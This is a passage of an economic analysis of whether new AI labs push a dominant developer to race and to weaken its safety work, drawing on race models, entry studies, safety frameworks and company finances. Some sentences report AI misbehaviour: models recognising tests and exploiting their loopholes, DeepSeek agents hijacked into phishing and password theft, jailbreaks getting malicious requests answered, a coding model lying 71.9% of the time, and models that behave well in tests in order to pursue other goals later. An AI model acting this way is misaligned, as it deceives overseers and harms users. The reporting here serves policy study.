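For the threat of entry to make an incumbent race, the incumbent must also be unable to buy the invention afterwards. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, shows that if firms can sell patents, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race. In the example, both firms would gain if the entrant sold the smaller improvement to the incumbent for between 800 and 900. An AI developer would likewise have less reason to race if it expected to license a challenger's model and hire its team, as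 Microsoft did with Inflection.

### When research can fail

Gilbert and Newbery thought that their result would also hold if research were uncertain. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, argues that it can be reversed. In her model, spending more makes an early discovery likelier but never certain. If a firm succeeds at a constant rate *h*, the chance that it has made the discovery by time *t* is

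1 − *e*^(−*ht*).

The incumbent keeps earning its old profit until someone succeeds, so it gains less than the challenger from an early discovery. It therefore invests less, and the challenger wins more often than not.

But the threat can still make the incumbent hurry. In a model of this kind, with the larger improvement in the table, an interest rate of 10% and a research cost of 5,000*h*² a year, an incumbent working alone would choose a rate of about 0.48 and wait 25 months on average for the discovery. With one entrant in the race, the incumbent would choose about 1.37 and the entrant about 1.38, and one of them would succeed in less than five months on average. The incumbent invests slightly less than the entrant, as Reinganum found, but it works at nearly three times the rate it would have chosen alone.

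Gilbert cautions that Reinganum's result does not apply to every innovation. If the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one, an incumbent may invest more than twice as much as an entrant. Her model also assumes that past research gives a firm no advantage. Where experience does help, a leader may be able to make its rivals give up, as in Stiglitz's patent example. But Gilbert also describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which a leader relies on its accumulated knowledge while a follower spends more to catch up.

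In all these models, the entrant is already doing research. This describes a neolab without a product, which competes in research even though it does not yet compete for customers. A laboratory that does not exist yet is very unlikely to make the next discovery first, so it gives the incumbent little reason to hurry.

### Copying the leader or overtaking it

Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, thinks economists often confuse competition with imitation. In his account, firms innovate more when a better product would win or protect profitable sales. He calls this contestability, which is different from Baumol's free entry and exit. Firms innovate less when others can quickly copy what they produce.

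A company that distils the leader's models gives the leader less reason to rush than one that develops a better model independently. If a copier always needs four months after a release, the leader gains little by releasing three months early, because the copy also arrives three months early and the leader still has only four months without an equal. But if an independent challenger will release its model on a fixed date, the leader loses a month of sales without an equal for each month it spends testing.

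Copiers can still make the leader work faster on its next model, because it needs a successor once they catch up. But that pressure is weaker if the leader expects others to copy the successor before it earns much.

### A race in which caution costs speed

The economists' models don't distinguish between speeding up by spending more and speeding up by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the second. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

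Success is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on Δ, its lead in capability over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would then be its chance of success. If it accepts second place, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The leader therefore stays ahead as long as

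*s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, it can raise its safety level to 0.8. A leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity takes every precaution.

With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know about capabilities | Two teams | Five teams |
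|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about their own | 0% | 60% |
| Their own only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The risk is higher with five teams, and more information raises it or leaves it about the same. But when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is large enough, adding teams reduces the risk, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win.

The model has a fixed set of teams, so it doesn't describe entry directly. In it, a team with no competitors would take every precaution. When capabilities are public, a newcomer affects the leader only if it becomes the second-best team. This suggests that today's neolabs would put little pressure on a dominant developer until they came close to the frontier.

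Two assumptions limit how well the model applies to companies. First, only the winner builds anything, whereas AI developers can sell similar systems a few months apart. This probably exaggerates the pressure to be first. Second, the winning team loses everything it could have gained if there is a disaster. A company that expected other people to bear most of the harm would have less reason to be careful.

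The result about information also depends on what uninformed teams believe. In the model, they know the range of possible capabilities and judge their chances from that range. A dominant developer that could not observe its challengers might instead assume that one was about to overtake it.

### British industries and Intel

*The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity* (Aghion, Blundell and colleagues, 2009) finds that more entry by foreign companies led existing firms to innovate more and raise their productivity faster in British industries close to the technology frontier. In industries that had fallen behind, such entry discouraged innovation.

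They attribute this to each firm's chance of surviving. An incumbent near the frontier can hold off an advanced entrant by improving its technology, while one far behind expects to lose regardless. A dominant AI developer would by definition be near the frontier, so the theory predicts it would speed up if it thought a better model could protect its position.

An earlier version, Aghion, Blundell and colleagues (2007), describes the method. They counted foreign firms that set up new sites in Britain and measured an industry's distance from the frontier by comparing its labour productivity with that of the same industry in the United States. For establishments in a given industry, they estimated

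growth = *β*₁*E* + *β*₂*D* + *β*₃*ED* + other factors,

where *E* is entry in the previous year and *D* is distance from the frontier. The term *β*₃ measures how the effect of entry changes with distance. They also counted the American patents that British firms obtained, because productivity could have risen through copying the entrants.

Foreign companies might have chosen industries where British firms were already weak. Aghion and colleagues therefore used changes in entry that followed policy reforms, including the European Single Market Programme, privatisations under Margaret Thatcher and interventions by the British competition authority. This makes it more likely that entry caused the changes in innovation.

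The study used actual entry as a substitute for the threat of entry, which could not be observed. Its results therefore do not isolate the effect of challengers that never enter. If incumbents improved their products enough to keep challengers out, this measure could miss the most successful responses to a threat. The study also measured patents and productivity, but not whether firms worked less carefully.

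By contrast, *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) estimates that the quality of computer processors would have improved 4.2% faster if Intel had not faced its rival AMD. An improvement that took 12 months would have taken about 11 and a half. Higher prices would still have left consumers worse off by $12 billion a year.

Processors last for years, so Intel had to persuade customers to replace chips that still worked, and would have had to even without a rival. AI customers mostly pay by the month or by use, so a developer can keep charging them for the same model and has less need to improve it once they have no alternative. The estimate for Intel may therefore be a poor guide to how fast a dominant AI developer would improve its models.

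In an earlier version of the study, Gordon and Goettler (2010) report that competition does increase innovation if customers care enough about quality and little enough about price. Companies that buy AI for difficult programming or research may be such customers. But AMD was already selling processors, so the study compares a monopoly with a two-seller market and does not show how a monopolist responds to the threat of entry.

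### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says its safeguards would remain more protective than the other developer's.

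An existing rival or a new company could trigger this clause, but only by releasing a system. A dominant developer with the same clause could not invoke it merely because a well-funded laboratory had announced plans to compete. The developer might still shorten its testing in response to the announcement if its other rules gave it enough discretion.

In 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, arguing that less careful rivals would set the pace if it did. That argument would be much weaker for a dominant developer whose nearest possible competitor was years away, because a three-month pause would not give the competitor time to catch up. If a follower were four months behind, the same pause would use up most of the lead.

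Competing companies sometimes take precautions that a simple race would discourage. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several developers that added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The developers were competing at the time, yet they accepted some extra cost. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview may be another example, although the company could also have had commercial reasons.

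A developer can add a safeguard and still release a model on time, so these cases don't show that developers were willing to wait. Sam Altman promised to bring some releases forward after DeepSeek-R1, which shows that an existing rival can affect timing as well. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer that tests for as long as it used to might therefore learn less about each new model.

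They also count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks describe how each company intends to manage the risks of more capable models. Most of these measures are still voluntary, so a company under pressure can change its rules, as Anthropic did, instead of breaking them.

### Agreeing to slow down

Existing rivals could reduce the pressure to race by coordinating. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, discusses joint testing, reports of safety incidents, shared computing power and common standards. He also discusses an agreement to pause development if a model crosses a specified danger threshold, an idea he credits to Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett.

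Some AI developers already cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in a 2025 pilot. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has an information-sharing agreement, though it has published few details. These arrangements may help developers find problems sooner, but they don't limit how quickly anyone releases a model.

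A joint pause would raise more legal difficulties, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to reduce output. Felstead thinks even an unfounded fear of prosecution could discourage useful cooperation. He proposes clearer guidance and new legislation to protect some forms of safety coordination. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators to explain what safety coordination the law allows.

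Competition authorities normally regard slower innovation as a harm. In 2004 the FTC decided not to challenge a merger between Genzyme and Novazyme, the only two companies developing enzyme treatments for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. Shapiro argues that the FTC should have presumed the merger would reduce rivalry to innovate, unless the companies could show benefits that outweighed this. AI developers that wanted to slow down together would need to persuade a regulator that the delay itself could be a benefit.

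Even a lawful agreement binds only those who sign it. If the leading American developers paused for six months, a Chinese developer outside the agreement that was four months behind could catch up. A company founded on the first day of the pause would still be more than a year from the frontier when the pause ended, if it took as long as xAI to get there. Existing developers outside the agreement would therefore probably threaten a short pause more than new companies would, but both could threaten a pause of several years.

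A law can also bind companies founded after it was drafted. Felstead notes that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report on them. A newcomer covered by the Act would have to do this work too, so it could not gain time on the incumbent by skipping it.

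## Whether entrants would be less safe or safer than the incumbent

How a dominant developer would respond to a challenger depends partly on why customers might prefer the challenger's model. The incumbent has a reason to loosen its own rules if customers prefer the new model because it refuses fewer requests, and to tighten them if they prefer it because it is more dependable.

### Entering with weaker safeguards

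A well-known company with many users has more to lose from a scandal than one few people have heard of. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) presents a model in which this difference lets a newcomer match the incumbent with much less training data.

Each company in the model has a set of questions, each with one answer that is best for performance and another that is best for safety. The company labels a share *α* of its questions with the performance answer and the rest with the safety answer, then fits a linear regression to the labeled questions. It wants the best performance it can get without exceeding a limit on safety violations, *τ*, beyond which its reputation would suffer. The entrant's limit is looser because some regulations are stricter for developers that use a lot of computing power, and because the public finds more faults in an AI system with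 many users.

The market-entry threshold is the smallest number of examples with which the entrant performs at least as well as the incumbent while staying within its own limit on safety violations. An entrant may be able to match even an incumbent with unlimited data, because the incumbent has trained its model on a compromise between the two kinds of answer. If *L* measures how much the two kinds disagree, the compromise has a performance error of (1 − *α*)²*L* and a safety violation of *α*²*L*. The incumbent's limit, *τ*ᵢ, keeps *α* at or below √(*τ*ᵢ/*L*), so its performance error never falls below (√*L* − √*τ*ᵢ)².

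An entrant with no safety limit can train for performance alone. Its error shrinks roughly as *N*^(−*ν*), where *N* is its number of examples, so it catches up when

*N* ≈ (√*L* − √*τ*ᵢ)^(−2/*ν*).

This number is finite as long as the limit restricts the incumbent and the two kinds of answer differ. Jagadeesan and colleagues take *ν* = 0.34 from earlier measurements of language models. With *L* = 1, and ignoring constants, the formula gives:

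| Share of the incumbent's examples labelled for safety | Its performance error with unlimited data | Examples the entrant needs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 45 million |
| 10% | 0.01 | 760,000 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 13,000 |

The absolute numbers don't apply to real language models, but they show that the result is sensitive to the share of training the incumbent devotes to safety. Each time the incumbent doubles that share, the entrant needs only about 1/59 as much data.

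The entrant's advantage is smaller when the incumbent has little data, because both companies' errors then come mostly from the shortage and the entrant needs about as many examples as the incumbent. As the incumbent's dataset grows, the entrant's requirement grows more slowly than the dataset does. In the middle range, the entrant needs only about 68% more data when the incumbent doubles its own, and eventually the requirement stops growing.

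The entrant also has a smaller advantage if it faces a safety limit of its own. That advantage then depends on the gap between the best performance each company could reach with unlimited data. Halving that gap multiplies the data the entrant needs by about eight at first, and by 15 or more once the gap is small. If both companies faced the same limit, the entrant would have no advantage.

### How far the result carries over

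Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that entry of this kind leads to "a race to the bottom for safety". They list several simplifications, including that all users choose the model with the best overall performance, so nobody pays extra for safety or a specialised product. Their analysis also leaves open whether the entrant survives. If it grew, it would presumably attract the scrutiny it had escaped as a small company, and its advantage would shrink.

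The regression also builds in a conflict between safety and performance that real developers can sometimes avoid. For example, a developer can guard its weights or ban abusive accounts without making its model worse. If a single model could do perfectly on every objective, Jagadeesan and colleagues expect that an incumbent with unlimited data would keep all its users. Newcomers also lack things other than data, such as computing power, which is probably harder to get.

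A small market share doesn't always protect a company from scrutiny. Grok has far fewer users than ChatGPT, but people's use of it to digitally undress others caused a global uproar, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). A lab with a less famous owner than Elon Musk might have attracted less attention.

### Who would pay for a safer model

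Customers have a clear reason to pay for safety when they would bear the cost of a failure. Suppose a company's AI agents face 100 attempts a year to hijack them with malicious instructions, and each successful attempt costs the company $10,000. One model follows the malicious instructions 1% of the time and another follows them 12% of the time. The expected losses are $10,000 and $120,000 a year, so the company should be willing to pay up to $110,000 more a year for the first model. But it will pay nothing extra for either model if it can't tell which is safer.

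The same company gains much less from a model that refuses to help a stranger make a weapon. The victims would mostly be other people, so the company has little reason to pay for that protection unless courts or regulators make it bear some of the cost of the harm. An entrant that competes on safety may therefore push the incumbent to improve reliability and security, but not to do much about catastrophic risks.

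Staff may care more than customers do about harm to outsiders. Several OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic partly over safety, and a dominant developer that feared a similar departure would have reason to keep its safety researchers satisfied. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) cites research suggesting that developers often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

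A careful entrant can also help regulators by showing what is feasible. If one company publishes detailed limits or hires outside auditors, its rivals can't easily claim that these steps are impractical. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A newcomer whose framework promised the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, higher than any incumbent.

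A promise is useful for competition only if outsiders can check it. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often say they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, which makes it hard to tell whether they have kept their promises. For customers to take safety into account when choosing a model, an outside body would have to test competing models in the same way, repeat the tests for each major release and publish the results. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents, because tests can miss problems that appear in use.

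### Grades for nine developers

The closest thing to a public comparison is a twice-yearly index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute publishes companies' grades to put pressure on their reputations. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on matters ranging from testing to whistleblower protection, using a scale on which an A is worth 4.0.

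| Developer | Founded | Grade | Score | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2015 | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | 2004 | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 2019 | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | 2023 | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | 2023 | F | 0.33 | No |

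The three youngest companies have the three lowest scores, which fits the idea that newcomers take fewer precautions. But Anthropic, the next youngest, has the highest score. It entered after OpenAI and Google and made safety part of its appeal from the start, so a founder's aims may matter more than a company's age.

The index also rewards disclosure, and none of the bottom four answered its survey. A small company may take precautions but lack the staff to document them. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely a model behaves in use, which is what most customers would want to know.

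### DeepSeek and xAI

The US government has tested models from one entrant, DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow a hijacker's instructions. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. When the testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

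Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Poor security evidently did not stop people from trying them, although many of those downloads came before the results were public, and people who downloaded the models could add their own protections. The gap between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss, even though NIST is hardly a neutral judge of a Chinese competitor and the commerce secretary used the announcement to declare that American AI "dominates".

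These results don't confirm Jagadeesan and colleagues' model. DeepSeek had weaker safeguards, but its best model still trailed the best American one on almost every test. It might have trailed further with stronger safeguards, but nobody has measured that. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026, it reported capability and cost but no security results, so customers comparing V4 Pro with American models had much better information about price than about safety.

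xAI shows how little a published policy may commit a company to. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) noted. The following month, xAI (2025) published a framework for managing the risks of its models. To guard against loss of control, the company would release a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie when their instructions push them to.

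*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, attacked this rule. It argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with the most serious danger, a model that behaves well in tests in order to pursue other goals later, and that a limit of 50% would be far too high even for a relevant test. About a week after publishing the framework, xAI released a programming model that lied 71.9% of the time. The company explained that the model was less capable than Grok 4 and meant only for programming, but the framework made no exceptions for such models.

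xAI (2026) replaced the framework in June 2026 with one that covers more risks, including manipulation, and borrows much of its language from European rules. The company will now release a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable". The section on this judgement contains no figure that an outsider could use to show that xAI had broken its own rule.

Some staff objected to xAI's approach. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that two former employees complained to The Verge about a lack of safety standards. A former engineer, Devin Kim, is suing the company, alleging that it fired him in September 2025 for raising concerns about Grok. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reports that the co-founder who led research and safety left in February 2026, though he thanked Musk as he went. These departures may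 make it harder for xAI to hire, but they also mean that fewer people at the company would argue for caution. xAI's grade fell from D to F between the winter and summer editions of the index.

### Does a safety-minded entrant stay that way?

Anthropic is the best evidence that a company can promote safety and still win customers. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that the company received 40% of businesses' spending on language models, up from 12% in 2023, while OpenAI's share had fallen from 50% to 27%. The estimate doesn't show why customers switched, and some may have chosen Claude because it was very good at programming rather than because of Anthropic's caution.

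Anthropic has also lost business because of restrictions, despite having a better safety record than its rivals. Future of Life Institute reports that the company lost a Pentagon contract after refusing the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security.

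Anthropic has become less strict since it became a leading developer. In 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause, and it now seeks military work that it once banned. Yet its grades don't show a general decline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave it a C+ for its safety framework and an A- for sharing information. By the summer, the first grade had risen to a B- and the second had fallen to a B+. The experts could raise the safety framework grade after Anthropic dropped its pledge because they also considered how it identifies risks and who makes decisions.

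OpenAI also began as a safety-minded challenger to an incumbent, Google. The Future of Life Institute now recommends that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to override the company's own Safety Advisory Group. But Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pause commitments, and Meta did not enter the field as a champion of safety. Competition among all four developers is therefore a more likely explanation for the weaker commitments than a change that comes only with leading the market. A careful entrant that became dominant might face less competitive pressure, though rivals close behind could restore it.

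Anthropic and OpenAI both said in 2026 that they supported the option of slowing or pausing development. Both made this conditional on well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. A newcomer that refused could therefore keep leading developers from stopping even if they were willing to.

Safe Superintelligence has tried to avoid commercial pressure by putting off any release. Until it releases a model, it can't draw customers away from a less careful incumbent, and outsiders have no public model to test. It can still compete for researchers who want to work on safety. It is unknown whether it would keep to this plan if a rival were about to build superintelligence first.

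### Laws that exempt small developers

Jagadeesan and colleagues assumed that regulators would be easier on newcomers, and some laws are. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its framework. The law counts a developer as large if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish some information about new models and report critical incidents.

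Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence both fall below the revenue limit. A laboratory could spend billions of dollars and reach the frontier before it earned enough to need a framework. xAI can't use this exemption, because SpaceX owns it and affiliates' revenue counts. The fine is modest for the largest developers. Anthropic earned $1 million about every 12 minutes, on average, over the first nine months of 2026.

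The European Union's AI Act applies its rules on systemic risk regardless of a developer's revenue. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a safety framework. But the rules apply only to models on the European market, so a laboratory that released nothing would not have to follow them.

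An efficient entrant can also stay below a limit on training computation. DeepSeek's V3, the model behind R1, used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European limit. The European Commission can designate a model below the limit if it judges the model capable enough. But someone has to test the model before its developer knows which rules apply, and by then anyone may be able to download it.

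## What lower profits would do to safety spending

A developer that lost its excess profits to an entrant would probably cut some kinds of safety work more than others. Some safety work pays for itself, because customers pay more for a reliable model or because it prevents expensive accidents. Other work, such as research on dangers that customers have not yet encountered, brings in no revenue, so the developer needs spare money to fund it. A developer can also delay a model's release to run more tests or improve its security. Its ability to delay depends mainly on how long a lead it has, but delay also costs money.

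### Safety work that customers pay for

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a developer that sells access to its AI to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. The AI lowers an agency's costs, but it may also give a customer bad legal advice, which could hurt the agency's reputation or lead to a fine. In the main version of the analysis, the agencies, rather than the developer, bear all of these costs.

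Both sides can make the AI safer by collecting more training examples. The developer first decides how many to collect, then bargains over a fee with each client separately. Each client then decides how many examples of its own to add and how much to sell. A client's cost per unit sold is

*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^(*ρ*))^(*β*),

where *k* is the number of examples the client collects and *n* the number the developer collects. The cost with perfect training is *a*, while *b* and *β* determine how expensive accidents are and how quickly more examples reduce them. The exponent *ρ* is below 1 because a travel agency learns more from its own cases than from general ones. If *ρ* is 0.5, 10,000 of the developer's examples are worth 100 of the client's.

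Each client aims for a certain total of examples. If that total is 300 and the developer's examples are worth 100, the client collects 200 itself. If the developer's examples are worth 200, the client collects only 100, and the AI is no safer than before. The total rises only once the developer alone supplies more than 300. But the developer can profit from collecting examples even below that point, because it saves every client some of the expense and can charge for that.

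### Why a potential entrant changes the fee but not the safety work

Tsoy extends the analysis to include a second developer that could enter, and finds that this threat lowers the incumbent's fees but leaves its safety investment unchanged. A simplified example shows why. Suppose a developer has ten clients, and its AI saves each of them 100 a year after running costs. They split this gain equally, so each client pays a fee of 50 above running costs. Extra safety work would cost the developer 30 a year and save each client another 8. The developer could then charge each client 4 more, or 40 in total.

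Now suppose a potential entrant offers each client a deal that would leave it 60 better off than having no AI. Staying with the incumbent is then worth only 40 more than that deal, or 48 more with the safety work, and the client and the incumbent split this smaller amount.

| | Fee per client above running costs | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No entrant, no extra safety work | 50 | 500 |
| No entrant, extra safety work | 54 | 510 |
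| Potential entrant, no extra safety work | 20 | 200 |
| Potential entrant, extra safety work | 24 | 210 |

The threat of entry lowers the developer's profit by 300, but the safety work still adds 10 to that profit. The entrant gives clients a better alternative without changing how much they gain from additional safety or how much of that gain the developer can charge for.

This depends on the entrant being unable to copy the safety work. If the incumbent published its methods and the entrant could use them for free, clients would save the extra 8 with either company. The incumbent could not raise its fee, so it would lose the 30 it had spent. Entry pressure could therefore discourage a developer from sharing safety research even if it did not discourage the research itself.

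### When the developer can still break even

In Tsoy's extension, the entrant will serve a client that pays its running costs and the full cost of its safety work. If both companies offer the same AI and do the same safety work at a cost of 30, a client saves 30 by staying with the incumbent. The incumbent gets half of that saving, 15, from each of its ten clients, for a total of 150. It pays for the safety work only once, so it keeps 120.

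With a single client it would collect 15 and lose 15. In general, when clients pay a subscription, the incumbent makes a profit only if

*mφ* > 1,

where *m* is the number of clients and *φ* is the share of the gain that the developer wins in bargaining. Its profit comes entirely from spreading the cost of safety work over many clients. A group of clients that hired the entrant together could share that cost too, and the incumbent would then keep less.

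A per-token fee raises a client's cost on every sale, so the client loses business to its competitors and is less willing to pay the developer. Tsoy finds that developers earn more from subscriptions than from per-token fees and, for the same reason, invest at least as much in safety.

The break-even condition leaves out the cost of training new models, a frontier developer's largest expense, because Tsoy's developer pays only for running its AI and for safety work. If the developer in the table also had to spend 300 a year on training, it would earn 210 without an entrant and lose 90 with one. With an entrant, it would eventually have to stop operating, and its safety work would end too, even though that work was profitable.

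When open-weight models are available but clients don't switch to them, they lower the developer's fees without changing its safety investment, as an entrant does. But if clients do switch, no developer is paid to do safety work that everyone shares. Each client does its own, and total safety work falls if the developer had been doing more than the clients do for themselves.

Even without an entrant, the developer may spend too little on safety. Safety work that costs 50 and saves ten clients 8 each is worth doing, but a developer that gets half of the 80 saved would lose 10 on it. The clients would gain by contributing to the cost, but each bargains separately over its own fee.

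Tsoy covers ordinary accidents that more data can make rarer, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Tsoy also assumes that AI lowers clients' costs only slightly and that the developer cares only about profit. Such a developer would never do safety work that loses money, so the result doesn't apply to safety work that a company funds with spare money.

### Safety work paid for out of profits

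Suppose a dominant developer spends 20% of its profit on safety work that earns nothing. In the earlier worked example of a contestable market, the incumbent's annual profit was 1,125 with no threat of entry, 500 when entrants faced a sunk cost and a one-year response lag, and zero when entry was free.

| Yearly profit | Safety work at an assumed 20% |
|---|---|
| 1,125 | 225 |
| 500 | 100 |
| 0 | 0 |

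A company might instead protect a fixed budget. If it always spent 100 on safety research as long as it could afford to, the fall in profit from 1,125 to 500 would not change that spending. It would cut the budget only if it lost nearly all its profit. The threat of entry therefore affects safety spending most at a developer that expands safety research in good years.

Idle staff and computers make waiting expensive, but companies without rents have still delayed training. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for greater caution: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early signs that a coming model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic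 also delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express). Both companies had close rivals at the time. But another incident could have been very expensive, so the delays may have been partly in their commercial interest.

### Where the money comes from now

The best-known independent developers have so far paid for safety work mostly with investors' money. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* notes that Anthropic has made a net loss every year since its founding. Net losses exaggerate the problem, because they include accounting charges that grow when a company's shares become more valuable. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, put OpenAI's net loss for 2025 at about $38.5 billion.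 Without restructuring charges and other non-cash items it was $8 billion, according to the Financial Times figures in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO?*

Operating results exclude most of these charges. The OpenAI figures below come from 张 (2026), *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*, and the Anthropic figures come from The Indian Express, including its earlier article *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

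| | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8.06 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.69 billion |
| OpenAI, first quarter of 2026 | $5.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| OpenAI, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $12.3 billion |

Anthropic has recently started to make money. Engadget's *Anthropic lost $8 billion last year* reports an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, and thezvi gives an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion, an 11% margin, for the third quarter. It is too early to call this rent, since investors have put in far more than they have earned back.

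By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had never made a yearly profit, but it had raised $141.1 billion and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. A developer with such reserves could keep paying for safety research for years after competition from a new entrant had eliminated its profit margins.

But investors who expected entrants to take an incumbent's future profits would pay less for its new shares, as they would for a neolab's. A developer that depended on selling shares would then have to cut spending before any entrant arrived. Google and Meta are less exposed to this pressure because they have advertising income.

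### What developers disclose and what they have promised

Developers publish very little about how much they spend on safety. One of the few figures comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July. Press reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Mint describes it as safety's share of the computing used for AI-led research, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-led research's share of all research computing.

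Six percent of the $5.93 billion or more that Anthropic spent on training, research and internal computing in the first half of 2026 would be about $360 million. This estimate is crude because one week may not be typical and the two figures may not cover the same activities. It also leaves out salaries. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic considers its share conservative, and that some safety research needs people more than computers.

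The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending. The company said in the draft that the returns on safety work were unclear and that this work competed with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. Dario Amodei has been more optimistic, arguing in Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) that businesses want models they can easily understand and control. Both statements could be true if customers pay for reliability but not for research on more distant dangers.

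OpenAI made the most specific promise about safety spending. In July 2023, it said it would give a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that share, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Investors were still eager to fund the company, so a shortage of money is an unlikely explanation for the shortfall in computing power.

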